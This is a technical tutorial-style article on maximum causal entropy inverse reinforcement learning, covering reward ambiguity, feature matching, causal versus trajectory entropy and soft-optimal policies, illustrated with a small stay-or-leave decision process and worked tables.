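# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

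## The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually recordings of a person or machine that does a task well (the expert). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number for each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL as currently the most popular formulation. MCE IRL models the expert as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness in each choice of action.

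Inferring rewards from behaviour is useful because people can often do a task without being able to write down its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Both researchers were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could confidently assign weights to these. Replaying a recorded drive would not work because the traffic is different every time. Fitting a policy to the expert's individual decisions is more flexible, but it tends to need a lot of data, because small errors compound as the learner drifts into situations the expert never met. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe this as the main weakness of direct copying. If a reward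 can be found, it still applies in those situations.

### Decision processes, and a very small one

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Its discounted return is the expected value of

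r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

so that with γ = 0.5 a reward counts for half as much with each step of delay. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible return.

A minimal example, which we call stay-or-leave, is an MDP with one start state and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. Leaving gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that leaves at once gets a return of 3, one that stays once and then leaves gets 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and one that stays forever gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying n times before leaving gives a return of 2 + 0.5ⁿ. Each extra stay therefore lowers the return, so the optimal policy is to leave immediately.

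There is another way to describe a policy, and most of the theory depends on it. The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return is then just a weighted sum, Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a), over all states and actions. For the three plans above:

| Plan | ρ(stay) | ρ(leave) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay once, then leave | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
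| Stay for ever | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Not every set of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The numbers must satisfy a flow equation at every state s:

Σₐ ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted later arrivals. In the stay-or-leave example, the equation becomes ρ(stay) + ρ(leave) = 1 + 0.5 ρ(stay), and every row of the table satisfies it.

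Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that the match is exact in both directions. Any non-negative ρ that satisfies the flow equation belongs to some policy, and dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for its state recovers that policy. We can therefore search over occupancy measures instead of policies, which is much easier because the return and the constraints are linear in ρ. In stay-or-leave, the possible occupancy measures form a straight line from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The return falls steadily from 3 to 2 along this line, so the best point is the end at (0, 1).

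### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

An observer knows everything about the MDP except the rewards r, and sees the expert leave immediately every time. The observer must infer r from this behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. They put the rewards on states and relabelled the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets it out, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

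(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where R lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who carries on as the expert does. The condition therefore means that no single departure from the expert's action leads, on average, to better states.

Many rewards pass this test, and a constant reward is the extreme case. If every step gives reward c forever, every policy returns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. (In stay-or-leave the constant has to be zero, because leaving early forfeits later rewards.) Rewards that aren't constant can pass too. Leaving at once is optimal in stay-or-leave whenever r(leave) ≥ r(stay) + 0.5 r(leave), that is, whenever the reward for staying is at most half the reward for leaving. This holds for the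 true rewards, r(stay) = 1 and r(leave) = 3, but also for 0 and 0.01, and for −100 and 3.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best action by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards and an adjustable penalty for large ones. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. In stay-or-leave, the gap between leaving and staying once is 0.5 r(leave) − r(stay). With rewards capped at 3 in either direction and no size penalty, the gap is largest at r(stay) = −3 and r(leave) = 3. The inferred reward therefore makes staying as bad as leaving is good, although the expert mildly likes staying. Both rewards predict the same behaviour here, but their predictions differ if the reward for leaving is reduced by 2 in each. The agent should then stay for ever under the true reward (worth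 2, against 1 for leaving) but still leave under the inferred one.

Later work has described the ambiguity more precisely but has not removed it. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a "feasible set" of all the rewards an expert may be optimising, whether the expert is optimal or falls short by an amount within known bounds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to pick one reward from such a set, and chooses the one that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, computed a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one. This is arguably the most honest response, but Gleave and Toyer note that it is hard to scale and has only worked in fairly simple environments.

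### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided part of the problem. If the goal is to perform as well as the expert, it may not matter which reward is the right one.

Feature matching assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). The vector φ(s,a) describes the situation (for example, a collision or being in the middle lane), and the weights θ are unknown. The return of a policy π is then θ·μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner finds a policy whose totals equal the expert's, its return also equals the expert's, whatever θ is, because both returns apply the same weights to the same totals. If the match is only approximate, with the two vectors of totals within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

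In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection, repeating until the margin is below ε. The learner mixes the collected policies by picking one at random at the start of each episode. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds stays manageable and that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for k features and a failure probability of δ. With two features, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7,000 demonstrations. The bound covers the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

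The guarantee covers performance only. Abbeel and Ng were clear that their algorithm need not recover the expert's true reward, and matching does not pin down the behaviour either. Let the features in stay-or-leave simply count stays and leaves, and suppose the expert always stays exactly once and then leaves. The discounted totals are 1 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. At least two other ways of behaving have the same totals:

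- Toss a coin at the start, and either leave at once or stay for ever.
- Leave with probability 1/3 at every turn.

All three return 2.5 under the true reward, and they tie under any other weights. This doesn't contradict the one-to-one result of Syed and colleagues, because only the last is a policy in the strict sense of depending on the state alone. Coarser features remove even that uniqueness. A single feature that equals 1 for staying and 2 for leaving has a discounted total of exactly 2 under every policy, so matching it rules out no policy.

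### Experts who make mistakes

The expert who stays once before leaving makes a mistake that loses 0.5 under the true reward. Real demonstrations contain many such mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, after discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy.

If a method assumes that the expert is exactly optimal, a single mistake can make it reject the true reward. Suppose an expert leaves 99 times in 100 and stays once by accident. The method has to conclude that both actions were optimal, since the expert took both. This requires r(stay) to be exactly half of r(leave), and under any such reward every policy earns the same return. The one mistake has ruled out every informative reward, including the true one, and the other 99 observations cannot reverse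 this. In a larger MDP, a mistake forces actions to be equally good only in the state where it happened, so it rules out fewer rewards, but people make mistakes in many states. Gleave and Toyer point out that a set of human demonstrations may not be perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward.

Some methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart and colleagues observed that these methods struggle when no such reward exists, which they said is often the case, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the model leaves out something the demonstrator cared about.

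Feature matching copes better with a flawed expert, because Abbeel and Ng never required the expert to be optimal. However, their algorithm builds its answer out of policies that are each optimal for some reward, so it can only match a flawed expert by mixing them. If the expert stays exactly once and the algorithm starts from the policy that always leaves, it will add the policy that always stays. The algorithm then stops, because choosing between the two policies by coin toss matches the expert's totals on average. The resulting learner earns the same average reward as the expert, but it never stays exactly once.

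### Choosing the least committed answer

We still need a principled way to choose among behaviours that fit the data equally well. Ziebart and colleagues took one from statistical physics that uses two quantities. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p, −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable a draw from p is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n outcomes are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much worse q predicts draws from p than p itself does, and is zero only when the two are the same. With n possible outcomes, the entropy of p is log n minus its KL divergence to the uniform distribution, so raising the entropy moves p closer to uniform.

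In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what they know. He called this distribution "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice builds in a preference that the evidence does not support. Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification from game theory. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy choice minimises the expected log loss, a penalty for bad predictions.

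The three ways of behaving described earlier all have totals of 1 and 0.5, but they differ in how predictable they are. Always staying exactly once is completely predictable, which the totals don't justify. The coin toss is uncertain on the first turn and certain afterwards, which is just as arbitrary. Leaving with probability 1/3 at every turn spreads the uncertainty over all the choices and is the least committed of the three. It also gives some probability to every finite run of stays, so a demonstration that looks like a mistake no longer rules the model out.

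In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy to whole paths through an MDP. Causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent knew at the time, came later. It matters when the environment is random.

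## Causal entropy and how it differs from trajectory entropy

Jaynes's principle does not specify whether to maximise the entropy of whole paths or of the actions alone. The choice makes little difference in a predictable environment, but it can reverse the answer in a random environment.

### Probabilities for whole paths

A path, or trajectory, is the complete sequence of states and actions in an episode. In the 2008 method of Ziebart and colleagues, the highest-entropy distribution over paths that matches the expert's average feature totals has the form

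P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) is the total of each feature along the path and θ is the vector of reward weights, so θ·f(path) is the path's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. This model is MaxEnt IRL, and fitting it means finding the weights that make the observed paths most probable.

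The main alternative at the time assigned probabilities to single actions. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, for example, assumes the expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this makes a route's probability depend on how the roads branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The action model splits the probability evenly between the two roads out of A, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. On the way back, the roads branch differently, so the probabilities change. MaxEnt IRL gives each route 1/3 in both directions.

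The test used the Pittsburgh taxi traces, which covered 12 weeks, over 3,000 hours and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. Each route had 22 features, which counted miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and turns by sharpness and direction. The researchers trained each model on 20% of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end points.

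| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, which needs weights that make the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives, gives no probabilities. MaxEnt IRL beat every method it was compared with on every measure, with differences statistically significant at the 1% level. Its lead over the action model in picking a single route was only one or two percentage points, but the gap of 1.06 in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, MaxEnt IRL gave a typical real route almost three times as much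 probability as the action model did.

Ziebart and colleagues believed this was the largest IRL problem anyone had tried. The largest now seems to be a 2024 Google Maps project, which fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the largest published real-world application they know of.

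Road networks suit this method because they are close to deterministic: a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For environments where actions have random results, the 2008 paper offered an approximation, which multiplies the weight of each path by the probabilities of its transitions:

P(path) ≈ exp(θ·f(path)) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / Z

Ziebart and colleagues needed to assume that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still uses the formula, without that caveat, for experts who maximise reward plus the entropy of their policy.

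### Entropy without hindsight

The tools for properly handling random environments came from communication theory. In the 1960s Hans Marko worked on measuring how much information flows in each direction between two parties, and he tried his approach on the interactions of two monkeys. James Massey developed the idea into "directed information" in 1990, and Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) review later work in *Directed Information*. Causal entropy relies on causal conditioning, which comes from Gerhard Kramer's 1998 thesis. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) applied it to IRL in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

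Take an episode with states s₀, …, sₙ and actions a₀, …, aₙ. The probability of the actions causally conditioned on the states is

P(a‖s) = Π P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

with the product running over all times t. Each action depends only on the states so far and the earlier actions. The ordinary conditional probability, P(a|s), looks almost the same:

P(a|s) = Π P(aₜ | s₀, …, sₙ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

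Here sₙ replaces sₜ, so every action depends on the whole sequence of states, including those that come after it. No real agent knows these later states when it acts. They are also partly a result of the action, so they can reveal which action was taken.

In stay-or-leave, the full sequence of states determines the actions. If the agent is in the start state twice and then the episode ends, it must have stayed once and then left. The conditional entropy of the actions given all the states is therefore zero for every policy, so maximising it would not favour any policy over another.

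Causal entropy uses the causally conditioned probability instead. For a policy π that looks only at the current state, the discounted form is

H(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ)) ]

In general, causal entropy is at least as large as conditional entropy, because extra information can only reduce uncertainty on average.

We can now calculate the causal entropy of the three ways of behaving in stay-or-leave that share discounted totals of 1 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. Always staying exactly once and then leaving has a causal entropy of 0. Tossing a coin between leaving at once and staying for ever has a causal entropy of log 2 = 0.69, all of it from the first turn. An agent that leaves with probability 1/3 at every turn has an entropy of 0.64 per decision, and the expected discounted number of decisions is 1.5, so its causal entropy is 0.95, the maximum for these totals.

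The remaining candidate is joint entropy, the uncertainty of the whole path, states and actions together. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty of a sequence is the sum of the uncertainty of each item given the items before it. A path alternates between states and actions, so without discounting its entropy splits into two sums:

H(s,a) = Σ H(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

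The sum on the right is the causal entropy. The other sum is the entropy of the starting state and the transitions. Gleave and Toyer write the same split but weight the terms for time t by γᵗ.

The agent doesn't create the randomness in the transitions, but it can go where outcomes are uncertain. Maximising joint entropy gives it credit for doing so. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this credit "bonus entropy" and points out that it draws policies towards the most random parts of the environment.

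### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which returns 0, and a gamble, which returns +4 or −8 with equal probability. The gamble returns −2 on average.

In the causal model, the entropy includes only the uncertainty in the agent's choice. Reward plus entropy is highest when the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its mean return. The weights are e⁰ = 1 for the safe action and e⁻² = 0.135 for the gamble, so the agent gambles with probability 0.135/1.135 = 0.12.

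If we maximise reward plus joint entropy instead, the entropy of the gamble's outcome, log 2 = 0.69, is added to the gamble's value. This raises the value of the gamble from −2 to −1.31 and the probability of choosing it to 0.21.

The 2008 approximation goes much further. There are three paths, with these weights:

- Play safe: e⁰ = 1
- Gamble and win: 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3
- Gamble and lose: 0.5 × e⁻⁸ = 0.0002

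The gamble's total weight is 27.3, so its value is log 27.3 = 3.31 and its probability is 27.3/28.3 = 0.96. An agent following this policy loses 1.93 on average, compared with 0.24 under the causal policy.

| Model | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy | −2 | 0.12 |
| Joint entropy, with the true odds | −1.31 | 0.21 |
| 2008 path formula | 3.31 | 0.96 |

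The path formula goes wrong because it changes the odds. It gives an agent that gambles a 99.9994% chance of winning, which no policy can achieve because a policy controls the choice to gamble but not the outcome. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states more generally that in a random environment, the highest-entropy distribution over paths may not split into a policy and the true transition probabilities.

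*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) interprets this as if the agent could control the environment as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. Here the penalty for turning a 50% chance of winning into near certainty is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives the 3.31 in the table (4 − 0.69). Even for an outcome with a probability of one in a million, the penalty is only 13.8 units of reward.

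More generally, where the causal model uses the mean value of the next state, the path formula uses

α log E[exp(V/α)]

where V is the value of the next state and α is the temperature, the weight on the entropy term (1 in the example). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this overweights unlikely but favourable transitions. At a very high temperature the expression approaches the mean, and at a very low one it approaches the best possible outcome. In our example, the path formula favours the gamble at any temperature below about 8.3. Lowering the temperature brings the causal model closer to optimal behaviour, but it makes the path formula more reckless.

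The 2008 approximation has a small error when the variance of the outcome is small. At a temperature of 1, the error is roughly half that variance. If we shrink the gamble to +0.2 or −0.4, the formula gives −0.06, while the true mean is −0.1.

The path formula causes a worse problem in IRL than a bad policy, because the observer uses it to infer rewards from the expert's actions. Suppose the expert follows the causal model and gambles 12% of the time. An observer who uses the path formula knows that the safe action returns 0 and a win returns 4, and wants to infer the value of a loss. No value fits, because the gamble's value under the formula never falls below 3.31, however bad the loss is, so the formula always predicts at least 96% gambling. If the observer instead knows that a loss returns −8 and wants to infer the value of a win, the answer is −1.31. This wrongly implies that the expert,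 who is sensibly avoiding a bad bet, would prefer the safe action to a certain win.

Another way to correct the formula starts from probabilistic inference. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) observes that plain inference assumes state transitions are more likely to lead to good outcomes than they really are. To correct this, it fixes the transition probabilities at their true values and lets only the policy vary. The resulting objective is reward plus the entropy of the policy, which is the causal entropy.

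### When the two models agree

If every action has only one result and the starting state is fixed, the transition entropy is zero and joint entropy equals causal entropy. The value terms in the two models also agree, because the log of the average of exp(V) is V when there is only one V. This is why the taxi study could safely use paths. The causal model also assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three equally good routes from A to B.

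The match is exact only without discounting, because discounted causal entropy gives later decisions less weight, while path entropy weights all decisions equally. Gleave and Toyer recover the exponential form for discounted rewards by raising the probability of the action at time t to the power γᵗ, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability distribution. The stay-or-leave example shows why an adjustment like this is necessary. Every plan returns at least 2, so every path has a weight of at least e², or about 7.4. Because there are infinitely many paths, the sum of the weights is infinite and they cannot be normalized into probabilities. The causal model still has a well-defined policy in this example.

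### A guarantee about predictions

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues extended the game-theoretic argument for maximum entropy to sequences of actions. Someone has to predict an expert's actions one at a time, and knows the transition probabilities, the states so far and the expert's average feature totals. The forecaster's penalty is the log loss, −log of the probability given to the action that the expert then takes. The theorem says that the maximum causal entropy distribution solves

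min over P, max over P̃, of −Σ P̃(a,s) log P(a‖s)

The paper omits the minus sign here. P is the forecaster's model, and P̃ is the expert's true behaviour. An adversary may choose any P̃ that has the right feature totals and follows the real transition probabilities. No other forecaster has a lower worst-case loss.

In the stay-or-leave example, suppose the forecaster knows only that the expert's discounted totals are 1 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. Suppose also that losses are discounted at the same rate as rewards. A forecaster who gives leaving a probability of 1/3 at every turn loses log(3/2) = 0.41 for each stay and log 3 = 1.10 for each departure. The expected discounted loss is 1 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.95 for every expert with those totals, so the adversary can't change it by choosing a different one.

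Other forecasters have a larger worst-case loss. One who gives each action a probability of 1/2 loses 1.04 against every expert. One who is certain that the expert stays exactly once loses nothing if right, but has an infinite loss if the expert is the coin-tosser. No forecaster can guarantee a loss below 0.95, because the expert may leave with probability 1/3 at every turn. The best forecast is then the true one, and its average loss is 0.95, which is the causal entropy of that policy.

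The same reasoning holds in larger MDPs. If the forecaster uses the maximum causal entropy policy, the expected loss depends on the expert only through the feature totals and the starting state, because the expert and the forecaster's model have the same transition probabilities and the random parts cancel on average. According to Ziebart and colleagues, maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states does not guarantee this.

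The theorem also has a gambling version. In Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, minimising the worst-case log loss is equivalent to maximising the worst-case rate at which a gambler's money grows from bets on the agents' actions. This is because a gambler who divides the money according to a forecast multiplies it at each step by an amount proportional to the forecast probability of the action taken.

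The guarantee assumes exact feature totals and known dynamics, but real demonstrations give only estimates of the totals. It also covers only predictions of actions in the environment where the expert acted, so the reward behind those predictions may not be the expert's own.

### The 2010 experiments

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks, one of which was learning to hover a helicopter from poor demonstrations. They generated five flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of the optimal controller for a helicopter with linear, noisy dynamics and quadratic costs. They then learned one cost function from these flights with maximum causal entropy and another with maximum margin planning, computed the optimal controller for each, and scored both controllers on the true cost.

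The maximum margin controller did badly because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the same features as the noisy flights. The maximum causal entropy controller was at least as good as the demonstrations and often better. The theory leads us to expect this, since matching the quadratic features guarantees the same average cost as the demonstrator. With linear dynamics, the learned policy is the optimal controller plus random noise, and removing the noise can only lower the cost. The experiment shows that the method can learn from an imperfect expert, but it does not compare causal entropy with path entropy.

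In the car-repair task, a simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts until a car starts. The mechanic may care about the owner's costs, the garage's profit or the time taken, and sees only some of what is wrong with the car. Even with a tenth of the training data, maximum causal entropy predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model that predicts each action from how often it has occurred before. This is good evidence that modelling the mechanic's goals helps, although a frequency count is a weak baseline.

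The causal model was compared with a path model only on the pursuit-evasion task. Three agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid. Each agent has a mobility (the probability that an attempted move succeeds) between 0.2 and 1. It also receives a payoff between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. Play continues after two agents meet. The game produced some surprising behaviour, such as an evader helping its pursuer corner a more attractive target so that the pursuer would leave the evader alone.

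The researchers compared the maximum causal entropy model with a conditional random field, a standard model for sequences, which handled unknown future states by averaging over them, as the 2008 method did. They drew six random sets of mobilities and preferences and computed optimal policies for each set over a range of planning horizons. The simulated agents picked a horizon at random before choosing each action. Neither model described these agents exactly. Each model learned from five sequences of 40 steps and then predicted the actions in a sixth.

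The causal model consistently gave better predictions across the three agents and six settings. Ziebart and colleagues attributed this to the same fault as in the gamble. The other model values a move as if the agent could choose the next state, with a penalty equal to the negative log of that state's probability. It therefore treats an agent with a mobility of 0.2 as able to guarantee a successful move for a penalty of log 5 = 1.6 units of reward, when four out of five attempts actually fail. The game was small and the agents were artificial, so the result provides little evidence of how much the error matters for people.

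## Soft-optimal policies: from reward to behaviour

Before an observer can infer a reward from behaviour, they need to solve the reverse problem: given a reward, how would the expert act? In the causal model, the expert follows the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The soft-optimal policy maximises discounted reward plus α times discounted causal entropy. Although each choice affects both later rewards and later opportunities for randomness, the problem splits into single decisions, each of which has an exact formula.

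### A single decision

Take one state, and let Q(a) be the total value of action a, including everything that follows it. The agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the choice. Define

V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α)  and  p(a) = exp((Q(a) − V)/α)

The numbers p(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Rearranging the definition gives Q(a) = V + α log p(a), and substituting this into the objective gives

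Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π) = V − α KL(π‖p)

The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when π and p are the same. The best policy is therefore p, and its value is V.

The formula for V, called log-sum-exp, acts as a soft maximum. With n actions, it exceeds the highest Q by between 0 and α log n. Its derivative with respect to Q(a) is π(a), so a small increase in Q(a) raises V in proportion to how often the agent takes action a. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses a general version of this fact. If we replace the entropy bonus with another strongly convex penalty on the policy, the best policy is still the gradient of the resulting value with respect to Q.

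### Working back from a deadline

Now suppose the agent has a fixed number of turns. On the last turn nothing follows, so Q(s,a) is just r(s,a), and the formula above gives V for every state. One turn earlier, an action brings its reward now and the discounted average of V later. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

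π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The ordinary Bellman equations are the same except that V(s) is the largest Q(s,a). In stay-or-leave, with α = 1, Q(leave) is always 3 and the other values are as follows:

| Turns left | Q(stay) | V(start) | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.127 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 2.563 | 3.499 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 2.749 | 3.576 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 2.788 | 3.593 | 0.447 |
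| 5 | 2.796 | 3.596 | 0.449 |

The policy depends on the time left. On the last turn, the agent rarely stays, because if it does, it never collects the reward of 3 for leaving.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this to continuous states and actions, for a finite number of turns without discounting. There is still exactly one soft-optimal policy, and it has the same exponential form. The paper also shows that the soft values are differentiable in the reward, unlike ordinary optimal values, which have a kink wherever two plans tie.

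### Decisions without a deadline

Without a last turn, the calculation has no starting point, so we need values that satisfy all the soft Bellman equations at once. V(start) is settling down in the table, which suggests that such values exist.

To prove it, take any guess at V, compute Q from it, and then compute a new V from that Q. This operation is the soft backup. Suppose two guesses, V₁ and V₂, differ by at most ε in every state. Averaging over next states cannot increase the largest difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so the resulting Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most γε. Log-sum-exp never falls when a Q rises, and adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to V. Therefore

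new V₁ ≤ α log Σ exp((Q₂ + γε)/α) = new V₂ + γε

The same holds with the guesses swapped, so each backup multiplies the largest difference by at most γ. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) presents this proof and credits an earlier version to Fox and colleagues. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) uses the same property for any bounded, strongly convex penalty.

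There is therefore only one solution. If there were two, a backup would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible. Repeated backups from any starting guess converge to this solution. The solution doesn't depend on time, so neither does the policy.

We still need to check that this policy is the best one. By the single-decision formula, following some other policy π for one turn in state s, and receiving V afterwards, is worth α KL(π‖π*) less than V(s), where π* is the policy from the soft Bellman equations. Adding up these losses over all turns gives

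value of π* − value of π = α E[ Σ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π*(·|sₜ)) ]

where the average is over the states that π visits. No policy can beat π*, and any policy that differs from it in a state it visits does worse.

For stay-or-leave, the equations reduce to

V = log( exp(1 + V/2) + exp(3) )

Substituting x = exp(V/2) gives the quadratic x² = ex + e³. Its positive solution is x = 6.042, so V(start) = 3.598 and Q(stay) = 2.799. The agent stays with probability 0.450 and leaves with probability 0.550.

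The expected discounted number of decisions is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.450) = 1.290, made up of 0.580 stays and 0.710 departures. The reward is therefore 0.580 + 3 × 0.710 = 2.710. Each decision has an entropy of 0.688, which gives a discounted total of 0.888, so reward and entropy sum to 3.598. An agent that always leaves gets a reward of 3 and no entropy, so it falls short by 0.598, which equals −log 0.550 and matches the formula for the loss.

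The agent stays often, even though staying once and then leaving yields 0.5 less reward than leaving immediately, partly because staying gives it another random choice on the next turn. A model that leaves this out, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, uses the ordinary values of 2.5 for staying and 3 for leaving, and predicts that the agent stays with probability 0.378. That policy collects slightly more reward (2.767), but its total with entropy is lower (3.584). Haarnoja and colleagues draw the same distinction between maximising entropy at the current step and planning to reach states that allow more of it later.

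### What the temperature does

The temperature α sets how much reward the agent gives up for randomness. In stay-or-leave:

| α | Probability of staying | Discounted reward | Causal entropy | V(start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 2.997 | 0.040 | 3.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.306 | 2.819 | 0.728 | 3.183 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 2.710 | 0.888 | 3.598 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 2.637 | 0.942 | 4.521 |
| 10 | 0.601 | 2.570 | 0.962 | 12.186 |

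As α approaches 0, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the agent always leaves. If several policies tie for the highest return, the policy approaches the most random of them.

As α grows, reward stops mattering and the agent maximises causal entropy alone. The probability of staying approaches 0.618 (the reciprocal of the golden ratio). Staying with probability 0.5 would give the most entropy per decision, for a discounted total of 0.924. Staying more often gives slightly less per decision but leads to more decisions, which raises the total to 0.962. The limiting policy is uniform if every state offers the same number of actions and the episode never ends.

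This makes it easy to mishandle the end of an episode. Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a finished episode as one that continues forever in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. That state should have only one action. If a programmer gives it two dummy actions, the agent collects an entropy bonus of 0.69 (at α = 1) at every step there, which raises the value of ending the episode.

There is a simple limit on how far the soft values can depart from the ordinary ones. With |A| actions, no decision has an entropy above log|A|, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

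V*(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ V*(s) + α log|A|/(1 − γ)

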